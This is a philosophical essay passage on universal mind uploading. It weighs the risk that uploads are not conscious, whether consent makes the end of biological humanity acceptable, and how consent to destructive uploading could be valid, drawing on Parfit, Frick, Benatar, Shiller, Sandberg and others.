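For illustration only, suppose that eight billion people upload and that there is a 10% chance that uploads have no experiences. Anyone who shares the median view in Caviola and Saad's survey should put that chance at least that high, because if no computer can be conscious, no upload can be. Suppose we also count a person as lost if their upload has no experiences.

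| | Expected number of people lost | Chance that everyone is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Each person runs a separate 10% risk | 800 million | Practically zero |
| Everyone shares a single 10% risk | 800 million | 10% |
| Everyone shares a single 10% risk, but 8 million people stay biological | 799.2 million | Zero from this cause |

If the risks are separate, the number of people lost would almost certainly be within 100,000 of 800 million. That would be the worst disaster in history, but it would not be extinction, because over seven billion people would remain. If the risk is shared, there is a 90% chance that nobody is lost and a 10% chance that everyone is, which would be consensual extinction.

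Real uploading would involve both individual and shared risks. A technician might botch a particular scan, and that upload would stammer or fail to recognise its sister, so the clinic could find the fault and improve. The shared risk is that no upload would have experiences, and that failure would produce no such symptoms.

The expected number of people lost is the same whether the risk is shared or separate, so whether the shared risk is worse depends on what is bad about extinction. Someone who holds the equivalence view and counts only the harm to those who die has little reason to prefer either gamble. On the further-loss view, the shared gamble is much worse because it adds a 10% chance of losing whatever else would end with humanity, including every conscious life that might have followed.

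The last row of the table shows the value of a biological remnant. If one person in a thousand stays biological, the expected number of people lost hardly changes, but a mistake about whether uploads are conscious could no longer lose everyone. The others can still upload, so the world gives up very little if uploads are conscious. This is a strong argument for keeping some people biological, and it requires only doubt about whether uploads are conscious, not a belief that biological life is better. Even if the risk of losing everyone were only 1%, the remnant would remove it.

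The remaining biological humans would have to have children, or biological humanity would still die out, only later. They would also need land and some protection from uploads who might want it. Even then, they would be only partial insurance against the possibility that uploads feel nothing. If unfeeling uploads had filled the galaxy, a few million people on Earth would be a poor substitute for what humanity might have become, unless they could later persuade the uploads to make room for them. That would be difficult, because each upload would be certain that it had feelings.

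Storing frozen embryos would be an easier precaution. But somebody would have to decide to use them, and if no biological humans were left, that decision would fall to uploads who saw no need. Using different kinds of hardware might also help divide the risk. If some people moved to artificial neurons and others to ordinary computers, Block's worry might apply to only one group, though Seth's could still apply to both.

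Self-interest won't reliably keep some people biological. One more person's decision to upload makes almost no difference to whether biological humanity continues, until very few are left, so each person could correctly reason that others would stay biological in case uploads have no experiences. But a dying woman who has already raised her children can follow Agar's advice for the terminally ill and upload without endangering the species. If her upload turns out to have no experiences, she has lost a few weeks of life and her children are still alive. Widespread uploading puts all of humanity at risk only if people stop having children or the young upload too.

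## Whether consent makes the end of biological humanity acceptable

In the base case, people stop having children and the young upload, so humanity gambles everything at once on uploads being conscious. They are conscious by stipulation, but biological humanity still ends. Whether everyone's consent makes that acceptable depends on what would have been bad about it without their consent.

### Going extinct and being extinct

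Torres distinguishes between going extinct, which is the process of dying out, and being extinct, which is the state that follows. A person can similarly fear dying because it may hurt, or fear being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or kills them early against their will, but they disagree about whether being extinct is bad.

If a plague killed all humans over a week, almost everybody would agree that things got worse with each death, up to the last one. On the equivalence view, things would then stop getting worse, because nobody would be left to harm. On the further-loss view, the last death would make things suddenly far worse, because humanity would also lose everything it might still have done or enjoyed. Derek Parfit thought the difference between peace and a war that killed 99% of people was much smaller than the difference between that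 war and one that killed everyone. On a third view, which Torres calls pro-extinctionism, things would begin to improve after the last death, because being extinct is better than continuing to exist.

In the base case, unlike the plague, everyone goes willingly and billions of conscious beings remain afterwards. Consent could improve only the process by which biological humanity ends, whereas the uploads might make up for what the world would otherwise lack afterwards.

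### If only the process matters

The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that we ought to make people happy but have no duty to create new people because they would be happy. He saw nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children, and he concluded that we have no obligation to keep humanity going.

Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can reject a principle, and only on their own behalf. She considers four complaints about extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, kill or hurt living people, and cause them psychological distress. She accepts only the last two, because living people can make those complaints for themselves. If extinction did nothing to living people against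 their will, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

On both views, the base case is acceptable so long as the process harms nobody who has not agreed to it, and consent is the main reason. Without it, eight billion people would have a strong objection to being uploaded, even if they all woke up as happy uploads.

Consent justifies less if uploading kills people. Tomas, who expected to die and wanted a successor, has no complaint against the clinic, but Ines, who expected to wake up, may have one. Even Tomas's permission does not make his death harmless. If he uploads at forty and would otherwise have lived happily to eighty, he loses forty good years. On the view that death harms us by depriving us of good life, his death was bad for him even though the clinic did not wrong him. With billions of people like Tomas, the base case would be a terrible process in which nobody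 had acted wrongly. Epicureans, who think death can't harm the person who dies, would see no harm in it.

The distress of the last biological humans also matters. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), Lionel Verney outlives everyone else in a pandemic and suffers terribly from loneliness. The last biological woman in the base case would be much better off, since she could call almost anyone she had ever known. The last children might find it harder. They would grow up with nobody younger than themselves, in schools that closed after they left, and they would have had no choice about being last, even though they later chose to upload.

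Suppose everyone uploads in the last week of life, and Olson is right that uploading kills them. They leave behind billions of happy successors who remember them. Now suppose everyone had instead died naturally that week and left nobody behind. The people who died lost almost nothing in either case, so the equivalence view gives no reason to prefer one ending to the other. Most people would strongly prefer the first, which suggests that they care about something besides the process of going extinct.

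One could also challenge the assumption that only people who exist can have a complaint. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2019) replies to Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who both set aside the interests of people who might never be born. If merely possible people could have a claim to exist, the consent of everyone alive would not be enough. But a couple who stop at two children also leave countless possible children unborn, and few of us think they have wronged anyone. Such claims would have to be weak, since parents could never meet them all.

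### What uploads would carry on

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" in *The Methods of Ethics*, though he saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy. He knew the refusal would be voluntary, but as a utilitarian he objected to the loss of the happiness that later generations would have had. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if the species lasted ten million more years with a steady population.

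If humanity died out because everyone chose not to have children, all those future lives would be lost. Universal uploading need not have this result, since uploads might live for thousands of years or create new minds. If they were happier than we are, the change would be good by Sidgwick's reasoning, even without people's agreement, except that forcing them would cause a great deal of misery. Consent therefore matters little to this kind of utilitarian in judging whether the end of humanity would be good or bad.

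Many philosophers doubt that adding up happiness explains what is bad about extinction. In a paper announced on the Queen's University website, Owen Clifton objects that a dystopia might contain more happiness on balance than a utopia. He considers whether the value of rational activity is a better explanation. That explanation would not obviously count against the base case either, since uploads reason just as well as the people they came from.

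Hans Jonas thought that human beings are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for what they do, so morality would vanish from the world if we did. He accepted that an individual might have a right to commit suicide but denied that humanity could ever have one. On this view, a unanimous vote to die out would be void, like a vote by a town's present residents to poison its wells forever. But if uploads can make promises and feel guilty about breaking them, the capacity that Jonas wanted to protect survives. He would have better grounds for objecting to the risk, because if everyone uploads before anyone knows whether uploads are conscious, they might eliminate every being capable of responsibility, and their consent doesn't make that less likely.

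In *Unfinished Business* (2023), Knutzen develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that it would be a shame for humanity's story to stop while long-term endeavours are incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science, in which each generation has built on what the last one learned, since no individual could understand much of nature alone. Not every worthwhile aim, however, is a reason to continue. Ensuring that nobody goes hungry may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but it gives us no reason to keep having people who might go hungry. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to go on, but uploads could look for it at least as well as we can. An uploaded physicist with a thousand years to work might finish what would otherwise take thirty generations.

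Most people, if asked what extinction would destroy, would name science, art and memory. The uploads keep all three, which makes this outcome very different from one in which everyone simply stops having children. Anyone who condemns both outcomes for the same reason has probably overlooked this difference.

### Attachment and final value

Samuel Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew you would live out your normal life but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks many of us would lose interest in much of what we now do. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. He calls the survival of other people after our deaths the collective afterlife, and he thinks we rely on it.

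Danaher argues that artificial offspring could provide a collective afterlife. Uploads seem even better suited to this role, because they would remember us. A novelist who learned that everyone would upload within a century could go on writing for the uploads. But an obstetrician training students might well lose motivation, as might a biologist whose search for a cancer cure had taken ten years and would take another hundred.

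According to Knutzen, Scheffler thinks that we are attached to a form of life with a particular culture and history, and that valuing something involves wanting it to last. Uploads could keep the jokes, friendships and songs, and could do something like dancing in virtual bodies. They would lose pregnancy, and they would also lose growing old together unless they chose to imitate it.

If the end of biological humanity would be a loss because things people are attached to would disappear, it is hard to see what people lose if they give those things up gladly. Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. If so, those generations could remove the reasons by no longer caring. But consenting to upload does not show that someone has stopped caring. For example, a woman might upload because her husband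 had, and still miss her garden centuries later.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers a reason to sustain humanity that would remain even if everyone stopped caring whether it survived. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is worth valuing for its own sake, somewhat as a great work of art is, and that the appropriate response to this value is to sustain it. If the joint owners of a Vermeer all agreed to burn it, none of them would wrong the others, but the painting would still be lost, and their agreement would not make up for the loss.

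Uploading may not destroy what Frick considers valuable for its own sake in humanity. His examples of what seems uniquely valuable about us are our sense of history, our cultural traditions and relationships between parents and children. Uploaded parents would still have their uploaded children, and uploads would know their history better than we know ours. Most of humanity's final value would survive if it lies mainly in such things, but none would if it also requires living human bodies, as Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity does. We can't determine from Frick's argument how much of humanity we could alter before that value is lost.

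Lenman doubts that there is any such loss. He argues that from an impersonal perspective it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears, because it must disappear at some point. The Vermeer will also crumble eventually, but that is a poor reason to destroy it now. Still, it is fair to ask Frick how many more centuries of biological humanity would be enough, and he could not easily name a number.

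### Debts to the dead

The dead, as well as the living, might have a claim on the future. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong our forebears, many of whom gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity. Extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile, and the people who made them can't consent to that.

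In their main example, a stranger called Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, who is very ill, although doing so will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most of us think Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the gift. More generally, if someone makes a great sacrifice she had no duty to make, reasonably expecting it to let others achieve a greater good, those others wrong her if they fail to promote that good.

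Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice would involve. She imagines giving her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will set up a college fund for their children, but they renovate their kitchen instead. She thinks they have not betrayed her trust, because they never agreed to anything, just as we never agreed to anything with our ancestors.

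Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray her trust but may have an adequate excuse. They also argue that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and that its beneficiaries always have some reason to make it more so. The strength of that reason depends partly on how much they would have to give up, and they never have to bear a greater sacrifice than the one the benefactor accepted. This seems a better account of gratitude than Finneron-Burns's, but it makes the obligation fairly easy to override. A soldier's death for his country a century ago gives his great-granddaughter a reason not to squander her freedom, but hardly a duty to have children she does not want.

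Suppose that in the liver case Jeff stays sober and uploads after four months, and the clinic incinerates his body, including Michael's piece of liver. If Jeff survives as an upload and lives for another thousand years, Michael has no reason to complain, because he gave up ten years of life to save Jeff, not the liver. If Olson is right, Jeff has died after four months, as he did in the original story, and has left behind someone who merely remembers being grateful. Michael might then feel cheated, although his sacrifice would have done some good by making the successor possible.

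In the base case, what we owe the dead therefore depends less on the end of biology than on whether people survive it and how much good the uploads do. Kaczmarek and Beard also hold that we owe it to benefactors to consider the moral reasons their sacrifices create, not to obey their wishes. So if a suffragette had pictured her great-granddaughters voting in person, it wouldn't matter that they voted as uploads instead.

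### Killing-extinction and dying-extinction

David Benatar believes that coming into existence always harms the person who does. A life contains pain, which is bad, and pleasure, which is good. If the person never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because there is nobody to miss it. He concludes that we should stop having children. He distinguishes a killing-extinction, in which something kills people off, from a dying-extinction, in which they live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He regards only the dying-extinction as morally acceptable.

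Most other pro-extinctionists also reject force. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members hope the biosphere will recover without us, has the motto "May we live long and die out". A few pro-extinctionists do want to kill everyone, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for using engineered pathogens to do it.

In terms of births, the base case is a dying-extinction, since people choose to stop having children and the population shrinks to nothing. If people survive uploading, this is gentler than the kind Benatar has in mind, because nobody dies. If uploading kills them, clinics destroy the brains of eight billion people, many of them healthy. Their consent means this is not a massacre, but they do not die of old age either. The closest comparison is a world in which everyone eventually asks for euthanasia, though some, like Ines, think they are asking for something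 else.

Benatar would have no reason to welcome this outcome. He wants extinction because it would end suffering, and the uploads can suffer, possibly for much longer than we do. Environmentalists might be happier with it if computers needed less of the Earth than farms do. For both, consent only makes the method permissible. The supposed benefit is the absence of suffering for Benatar, and of human demands on the Earth for environmentalists.

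Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, applies the word "pro-extinctionism" much more widely, to plans for replacing our species with uploads or AI. Torres complains that people who favour such plans say they oppose human extinction when they oppose only final extinction, in which we leave no successors. The complaint is reasonable as a demand for plain speaking, since a politician who promised to prevent human extinction but privately considered uploads an acceptable replacement would mislead most voters.

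But Torres mostly favours the equivalence view. If people uploaded freely and survived, that view would give no reason to regret the result. Torres can object, as the same essay argues, that uploads would not be the people who made them, because a program, unlike a self, can be copied. The base case would then involve billions of deaths. That is an objection to how biological humanity would end. Objecting to its ending under any circumstances requires the further-loss view.

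### Replacing ourselves with something better

Some philosophers think that replacing humanity could be a good thing to do even if it counts as extinction. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to make them without our worst faults, such as cruelty, hopeless desires and bodies that decay.
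3. If a modest sacrifice on our part would make life far better for those who come after us, we should make it, even if different individuals would then come to exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would do more good if they supported artificial beings than if they supported human beings.
5. So, once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

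Premise 3 is the argument's central moral claim. Shiller supports it by noting that most people accept a parallel principle, that it is wrong to make future lives much worse for a small gain. For example, wrecking the climate would be wrong even if it also changed who was born, so that the people living with the damage would not otherwise have existed. Shiller sees no clear line between refusing to choose a worse future and choosing a better one.

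He describes replacement as the "good and decent" thing for us to do as a species, and leaves open whether it is a duty. On his account, humans could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not defend force or suicide, or claim that anyone should stop people having biological children.

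Shiller answers three objections. Struggle and imperfection may make a life richer, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of both, and designers could include whatever amount was best. We might use medicine to improve humans instead of replacing them, but this would probably be harder than designing new beings from scratch, and the improved humans would still need farmland. We might want to keep humans for the sake of diversity, but artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

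The argument is weakest in its treatment of resources. If two villages shared a valley and one got far more happiness out of each field, hardly anyone would say that the other village ought to stop having children and leave the fields to its neighbours, or even that doing so would be decent. Shiller could answer that the difference between the villages is small, whereas artificial lives might be vastly better. But the suggestion doesn't become much more attractive if one village is ten times as happy as the other. People seem entitled to a fair share of the world without having to prove that they make the best use of it.

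Shiller says that readers may treat the paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion discredits its premises. Premise 3 is then the natural one to weaken, because one can accept a duty to leave future generations a decent life without accepting a duty to replace them with the happiest possible beings.

The base case also does not fully fit Shiller's argument. Faithful uploads keep the vanity and bad temper of the people they came from, so premise 2 fails at first, though they would not age and might need fewer resources. If uploading kills people who had decades to live, the harm to the present generation is not small, and premise 3 does not apply. Consent doesn't supply the missing benefit, so the argument would not support eight billion people willingly letting themselves be replaced by successors with worse lives, as in Ord's desired dystopia.

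### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take almost the opposite attitude to humanity. They hold that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and that our disappearance would be a loss to the universe. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if nothing of value exists beyond Earth, life here accounts for all the value in the universe. If climate change or an incurable virus threatened to wipe us out, they think we should make humanoid robots that learned to reproduce our best characteristics, so that some of this value would outlast us.

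Lavazza and Vilaça propose having successors ready only as a fallback, in case of a catastrophe such as a virus or a ruined climate. Nobody faces such a catastrophe in the base case, and their reasons for having successors ready are not reasons for letting the successors take over. If humanity has the value they say it has, its members' agreement would not obviously entitle them to discard it.

Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that preparing for extinction could divert effort from preventing it, though he accepts that ignoring the worst case might be irresponsible. He is more doubtful about Lavazza and Vilaça's willingness to accept successors without experiences. On some versions of the psychological view, people might survive as unconscious machines if the right beliefs, desires and memories continued, and might go on acquiring knowledge and finishing novels.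 Erler suspects that few of us would want extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even one who played the piano superbly.

If the successors were conscious and were the same individuals as before, Erler would call the result a "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappears but the people who made it up survive. Someone who accepts the psychological view would describe the base case this way. But the description does not require consent, so it would fit forced uploading equally well.

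### Losses that nobody can waive

A patient can waive her right not to be cut open because the right is hers. Similarly, people who understand uploading and choose it can waive their complaints about losing their bodies, their biological futures, and perhaps their lives. If those complaints were all that was wrong with the end of biological humanity, everyone's free consent would leave no one with a complaint. But consent does not remove a loss that belongs to no one. The owners of a Vermeer can give up their claims against one another, but they can't make the painting less valuable by doing so.

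We can more easily judge whether the base case involves a loss of that kind if we hold the other losses constant. Imagine two worlds with the same number of people, equally happy and equally good at physics and poetry. In one, everyone is an upload. In the other, a million people are biological humans who live in a valley and have children. Everyone in both worlds is content with how they live, and the uploads are undoubtedly conscious. If you think the world with the valley is better, you probably believe that biological humanity has value beyond what it does for anyone, and even unanimous consent would not make up for its loss. If you are indifferent, you have no reason to regret the base case once you are sure that people survive it.

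I would expect many people to prefer the valley, though not by much.

Such a preference would make the base case somewhat regrettable, but it would not show that anyone had acted wrongly. Preserving *Homo sapiens*, unlike preserving a painting, would require some people to stay biological and to bear and raise biological children, perhaps for the sake of a value they did not feel. Forcing them to do so would be far worse than letting the species end.

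## Whose consent would be needed, and to what

If nobody may force people to stay biological, much depends on whether their consent to upload is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient gives valid consent if she is capable of making the decision, has the relevant information, understands it and agrees voluntarily. Research volunteers can also withdraw at any point. Doctors need not fully meet every condition for a routine blood test, but the standard rises when a procedure is risky, changes someone's life or raises controversial questions of value. It also rises when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and nobody is supervising. A commercial clinic that offered destructive uploading would therefore have to meet about the highest standard.

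### What the patient agrees to

People consent to an act under some description. A man who lets his doctor touch his testicles to check for cancer has not agreed to be touched there for any other reason. The wording of an uploading consent form therefore matters. If Olson is right, no clinic can do what "I agree to move to a computer" describes. "I agree that technicians will slice my brain, image the slices and run a program based on the images" is accurate on any theory of what a person is.

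But accurately describing the physical procedure isn't enough, because someone like Ines could agree to every step and still expect to wake up. The consent form would also have to state that nobody knows whether the patient will survive or whether her upload will have experiences.

Courts have used several standards for how much a doctor must disclose. One is what the profession customarily discloses, but early uploading clinics would have no customs, or only ones that suited the clinics. Another is what a reasonable patient would want to know, which must include the dispute over whether people survive uploading. The most demanding is what the particular patient would want to know, given her values. If she believes she has a soul, the clinic should tell her that it doesn't know whether a soul would be transferred with the data.

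Disclosure can also mislead by being too pessimistic about uploading. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* imagines people a century from now asking in disbelief why their grandparents rejected brain preservation and uploading, and concluding that their grandparents died of ignorance and superstition. If uploading does preserve people, a dying man who refused it because his doctor presented Olson's argument as settled fact would have died when he could have survived.

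### Understanding what nobody knows

Patients can consent to an early drug trial before anyone knows the side effects, and later patients learn from the results. Later uploaders could not learn from the first uploads in this way, because those uploads would report success whether or not the procedure had worked.

Becoming an upload might also be what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that people can't imagine beforehand and that may change what they care about. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a person's consent is valid only if she understands what she is authorising, which seems to rule out consent to anything so unfamiliar. But Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything she ought to have been told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another view, that patients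 can consent to something they understand poorly as long as they know they understand it poorly.

That last view suits uploading well. A woman of ninety who says she doesn't know whether she will wake up, but would like to try anyway, understands her situation about as well as anyone can. The same isn't true of a man of thirty who is certain he will wake up because an advertisement said so.

People's opinions about identity may also change. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, observes that people who think identity depends on a pattern generally favour brain emulation, but also tend to accept enhancements that would change the pattern. Its author is willing, in theory, to give up his present self for a better version, but adds that it remains to be seen whether he would still be willing just before the scan. A careful clinic would therefore ask its clients for consent more than once,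 some months apart.

Apart from economic pressure, the main threat to voluntariness is temptation, though it is a problem mainly if the uploading clinic exaggerates the chance of success. Bioethicists worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that people stop thinking properly about the risks, such as a large sum of cash for a kidney. Thousands of years of life would be more tempting than any sum, but long life is the purpose of the treatment, and nobody thinks that wanting a cure badly stops a cancer patient from consenting to it.

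### No way back

A patient could change her mind until the technicians began, but not afterwards. Many legitimate operations, such as amputations, are irreversible too, but an amputee can still complain or sue. If uploading kills the patient, nobody remains who could regret having agreed to it. If she survives, she may regret it, but she can't return to her body. She could withdraw only by asking someone to switch her off, whereas a volunteer who withdraws from a drug trial can go on living.

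The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be unable to sign away some rights of withdrawal, just as they can't sell themselves into slavery. If that applied to uploading, no destructive procedure could be legitimate. This seems too strict. The right to leave a trial protects volunteers from being controlled by researchers, and an upload with secure legal rights might be under nobody's control. The risk of such control is a good reason to forbid clinics from owning or running the uploads they make.

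Gradual uploading would let a patient stop partway, for example after surgeons had replaced a tenth of her brain, and keep the rest. But if her experiences were fading, she might not notice, so she might not know she had a reason to stop.

### Asking the upload afterwards

Perhaps the upload could make up for any defect in the original consent by approving the decision later. Chwang defends the idea that consent given after the event can count. One objection is that people look back with nostalgia and forget what they disliked. Chwang replies that people also look forward too optimistically, yet we don't conclude that advance consent never counts.

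This is a fair reply when the person who consents beforehand is the same person who approves afterward, but with uploading that is in dispute. If the upload is the patient, her approval might excuse an omission from the consent form. If she is someone new, her approval can't stand in for the patient's, just as an heir's approval can't excuse an operation that killed his aunt. We would have to know whether the patient had survived before we could know whether the approval counted.

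Uploads could still describe their lives to people deciding whether to join them. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that even if nobody can imagine motherhood beforehand, a woman can choose it rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. Uploads may have an even stronger bias, because if they are new people, they owe their own existence to the procedure, and most people are glad to exist.

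A new person would also not have consented to anything the original agreed to. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask whether an emulation would be bound by a contract it had no part in signing. They discuss the first person to be uploaded and assume this person will still be alive afterwards. In the base case the original is gone, so the upload would be left with a mortgage, a job and a husband that somebody else had chosen.

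### Children and people who lack capacity

Hawkins and Charland (2008) explain in *Decision-Making Capacity* that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, and sometimes that children who meet certain criteria can. The age of majority ranges from 15 to 21 around the world, and Feygin and colleagues propose a minimum age of 21 for the first uploads.

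Parents normally decide about operations for young children. Suppose the parents of a dying six-year-old want to upload her. Uploading saves her life if it works, but if Olson is right, she dies a few weeks early and the upload is a different child who remembers being her. It would be reasonable to let them take that chance, but not with a healthy child, who can decide for herself in fifteen years. Waiting would be harder for her, though, if everyone she knew had already uploaded.

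Doctors treating an adult who lacks capacity look for an advance directive or ask a proxy to decide. A directive to upload someone once her dementia became severe would be almost useless, because a faithful upload would have dementia too. She would have to upload early, while she could still decide for herself. A man who has had a profound intellectual disability since birth has never been able to form a view about uploading, so his proxy would have to decide for him by relying on an unproven theory of personal identity. The base case avoids this difficulty only by assuming that everyone has the capacity to make an informed choice and makes one.

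Feygin and colleagues expect the first upload to become superintelligent, so they want to choose that person carefully and would exclude people with dementia, brain injuries and various psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. If clinics applied the same exclusions to everyone, the remaining biological humans would largely be people the clinics had turned away, many of whom were able to decide for themselves.

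Emergencies could also lead to people being uploaded without their consent. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025) describes a patient mortally injured in a car crash who has hours to choose between a brain scan for uploading and a dangerous brain transplant. If she were unconscious, doctors would have to choose for her, and they usually treat unconscious patients on the assumption that most people would agree to treatment. Once nearly everyone uploaded, a hospital could use the same reasoning to upload any unconscious holdout who wasn't carrying a card that forbade it. Some countries presume consent to organ donation in a similar way, but a dead donor has much less to lose. Silence should not count as consent to uploading, even if almost everyone else chooses it.

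### People who stay and people never born

Other people's uploading affects holdouts even if nobody does anything to them. A woman who wants to stay biological may lose her choir, her midwife and most of the men she might have married. But she can't veto her neighbours' decisions, just as the last families in an emptying village can't forbid the others to move to the city. Holdouts may be owed help, but other people don't need their consent to upload.

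Feygin and colleagues suggest also seeking informed consent from a volunteer's close relatives, because uploading would expose private memories of them. The relatives' secrets deserve protection, but giving them a veto would let an estranged brother stop a dying woman from uploading. Strict limits on who could read an upload's memories would protect his privacy without giving him a veto.

Nobody can ask for consent from the people who would have been born if biological humanity had continued. The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous, makes it hard to say that anyone wrongs them. We usually harm people by making them worse off than they would have been, but some choices determine who will exist. Suppose a couple can either have a biological child now or upload and create a digital child later. These would be different children. If the couple wait, the digital child can't complain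 that she should have been biological, because she would not have existed otherwise. The biological child can't complain either, because she never exists.

Parfit still thought such choices could be wrong. If a couple could have a healthy child by waiting two months, but knowingly conceive one now who will be in constant pain, most of us think they have done something wrong even if the child is glad to be alive. The quality of future lives can therefore be a reason for or against uploading, but it makes no sense to say that the unborn have withheld their consent.

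### An outcome that nobody chose

Even if every living person's consent were valid, each would have agreed only to what a clinic did to their own brain. In the base case, the end of biological humanity is not on any consent form, and eight billion people signing these forms would not have collectively decided to end it.

Individual decisions to upload might even lead to an outcome everyone dislikes. Suppose everyone would most like to upload while enough others stay behind to keep biological humanity going. Their second choice is for everyone to stay biological, and their last choice is for everyone to upload. Since one more upload hardly affects the species, each person does better by uploading, whatever the others do. All eight billion then upload freely, with full information, and get their last choice.

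Everyone might choose to upload even if they wanted biological humanity to continue. An enforceable agreement that some people would stay biological could prevent that outcome, but making one would be a collective decision. If people were instead content for biological humanity to end, a vote would confirm the outcome their separate choices were already producing. Their consent forms would look the same in both cases, so the forms wouldn't show whether people wanted biological humanity to end.

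### The species or the body

The legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argue in *Protecting the Endangered Human* that decisions to alter the human species belong to everyone. They were writing about cloning and inheritable genetic changes, and they drafted a treaty that would require countries to ban starting a pregnancy by either method. They say that no scientist or company has the moral warrant to redesign human beings, any more than to design a lethal virus. In their view, only a democratic body representing everyone on the planet should decide, and they name the United Nations in a footnote as the only current candidate. They want a ban to come first, so that anyone who favours a technique must argue for changing the law.

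Some of this applies poorly to uploading. Cloning and genetic changes produce children who had no say in the matter, whereas an adult who uploads alters only herself. If a thousand people upload, *Homo sapiens* loses a thousand members but is otherwise unchanged. But Annas and colleagues also fear that a new species would see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first. Uploads who thought faster and never aged could provoke the same fears. The danger would be greatest while there were large numbers of both uploads and biological humans, so even if the base case ends peacefully, the transition might not be safe.

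Governments already restrict some individual choices partly for the sake of the species. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts more than 50 nations whose laws and regulations restrict altering the genes of future generations. They include 29 that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty on human rights and biomedicine. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* points out that this treaty is notable for its concern with the species as well as with individuals and society. But countries adopted these rules separately, so the rules are not the worldwide democratic decision that Annas and colleagues have in mind.

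In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) defends each person's right to modify their own body. He argues that the rights to life and to seek happiness would be worth little without freedom to act, and that nobody is free if someone else controls their body. Morphological freedom is a negative right, so other people must not interfere but need not help. It protects holdouts as well as uploaders, because nobody may force a person to change.

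Sandberg distrusts society-wide decisions because a central authority "broadcasts" its errors. A government's mistake affects everyone under it, while an individual's mistake mostly affects that individual. This is usually a good argument, but people who all uploaded by the same method would share one outcome, so billions of private decisions could spread an error as widely as a government could. Sandberg thinks there is little risk that everyone would make the same choice in a society that values diversity. He is probably right, but the base case assumes that everyone chooses to upload.

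He also limits his argument to informed, consenting adults. In a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, he says that if the right rests on autonomy, it does not cover changes that undermine autonomy, as death certainly does. If Olson is right, a person who uploads does not end up with a modified body, and would need a right to die instead. The chapter also reports Dale Carrico's objection that being left alone is not enough for real consent, which also requires things like trustworthy information and a guaranteed income.

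Everyone has some stake in whether biological humanity continues, but this stake doesn't entitle them to decide what happens to a stranger's brain.

### If 99% wish to upload

Suppose that, of eight billion people, 7.92 billion wish to upload and 80 million do not. Three simple rules lead to very different results.

| Rule | The 7.92 billion | The 80 million | Biological humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
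| Each person decides | Upload | Stay biological | Continues if enough of them have children |
| The majority decides for everyone | Upload | Have to upload | Ends |
| Nobody may upload unless everyone agrees | Have to stay biological | Stay biological | Continues |

The majority rule is the worst. A 99% vote for universal uploading would authorise the forced uploading of about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. It would be little better if the vote went the other way, because the majority could then forbid as many people to upload, including those with weeks to live. The majority could vote to let everyone choose, but that would amount to adopting the first rule.

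Unanimity protects the 80 million completely, but it would let one person in eight billion stop all the others. It also favours the status quo. The rule could equally require everyone's agreement before anyone has another biological child, and a single objector could then cause the extinction it was meant to prevent.

If each person decides, nobody controls anyone else's body, and the species survives for as long as enough people want to belong to it. Enough holdouts could in effect veto terminal extinction, but a single holdout could only delay it by a lifetime. Even 80 million people, about 1% of humanity, might struggle if they were evenly scattered, since a town of 10,000 would be left with 100 people, too few for a hospital or much of a school. They would need to move closer together, and they might need the uploads' help to do it.

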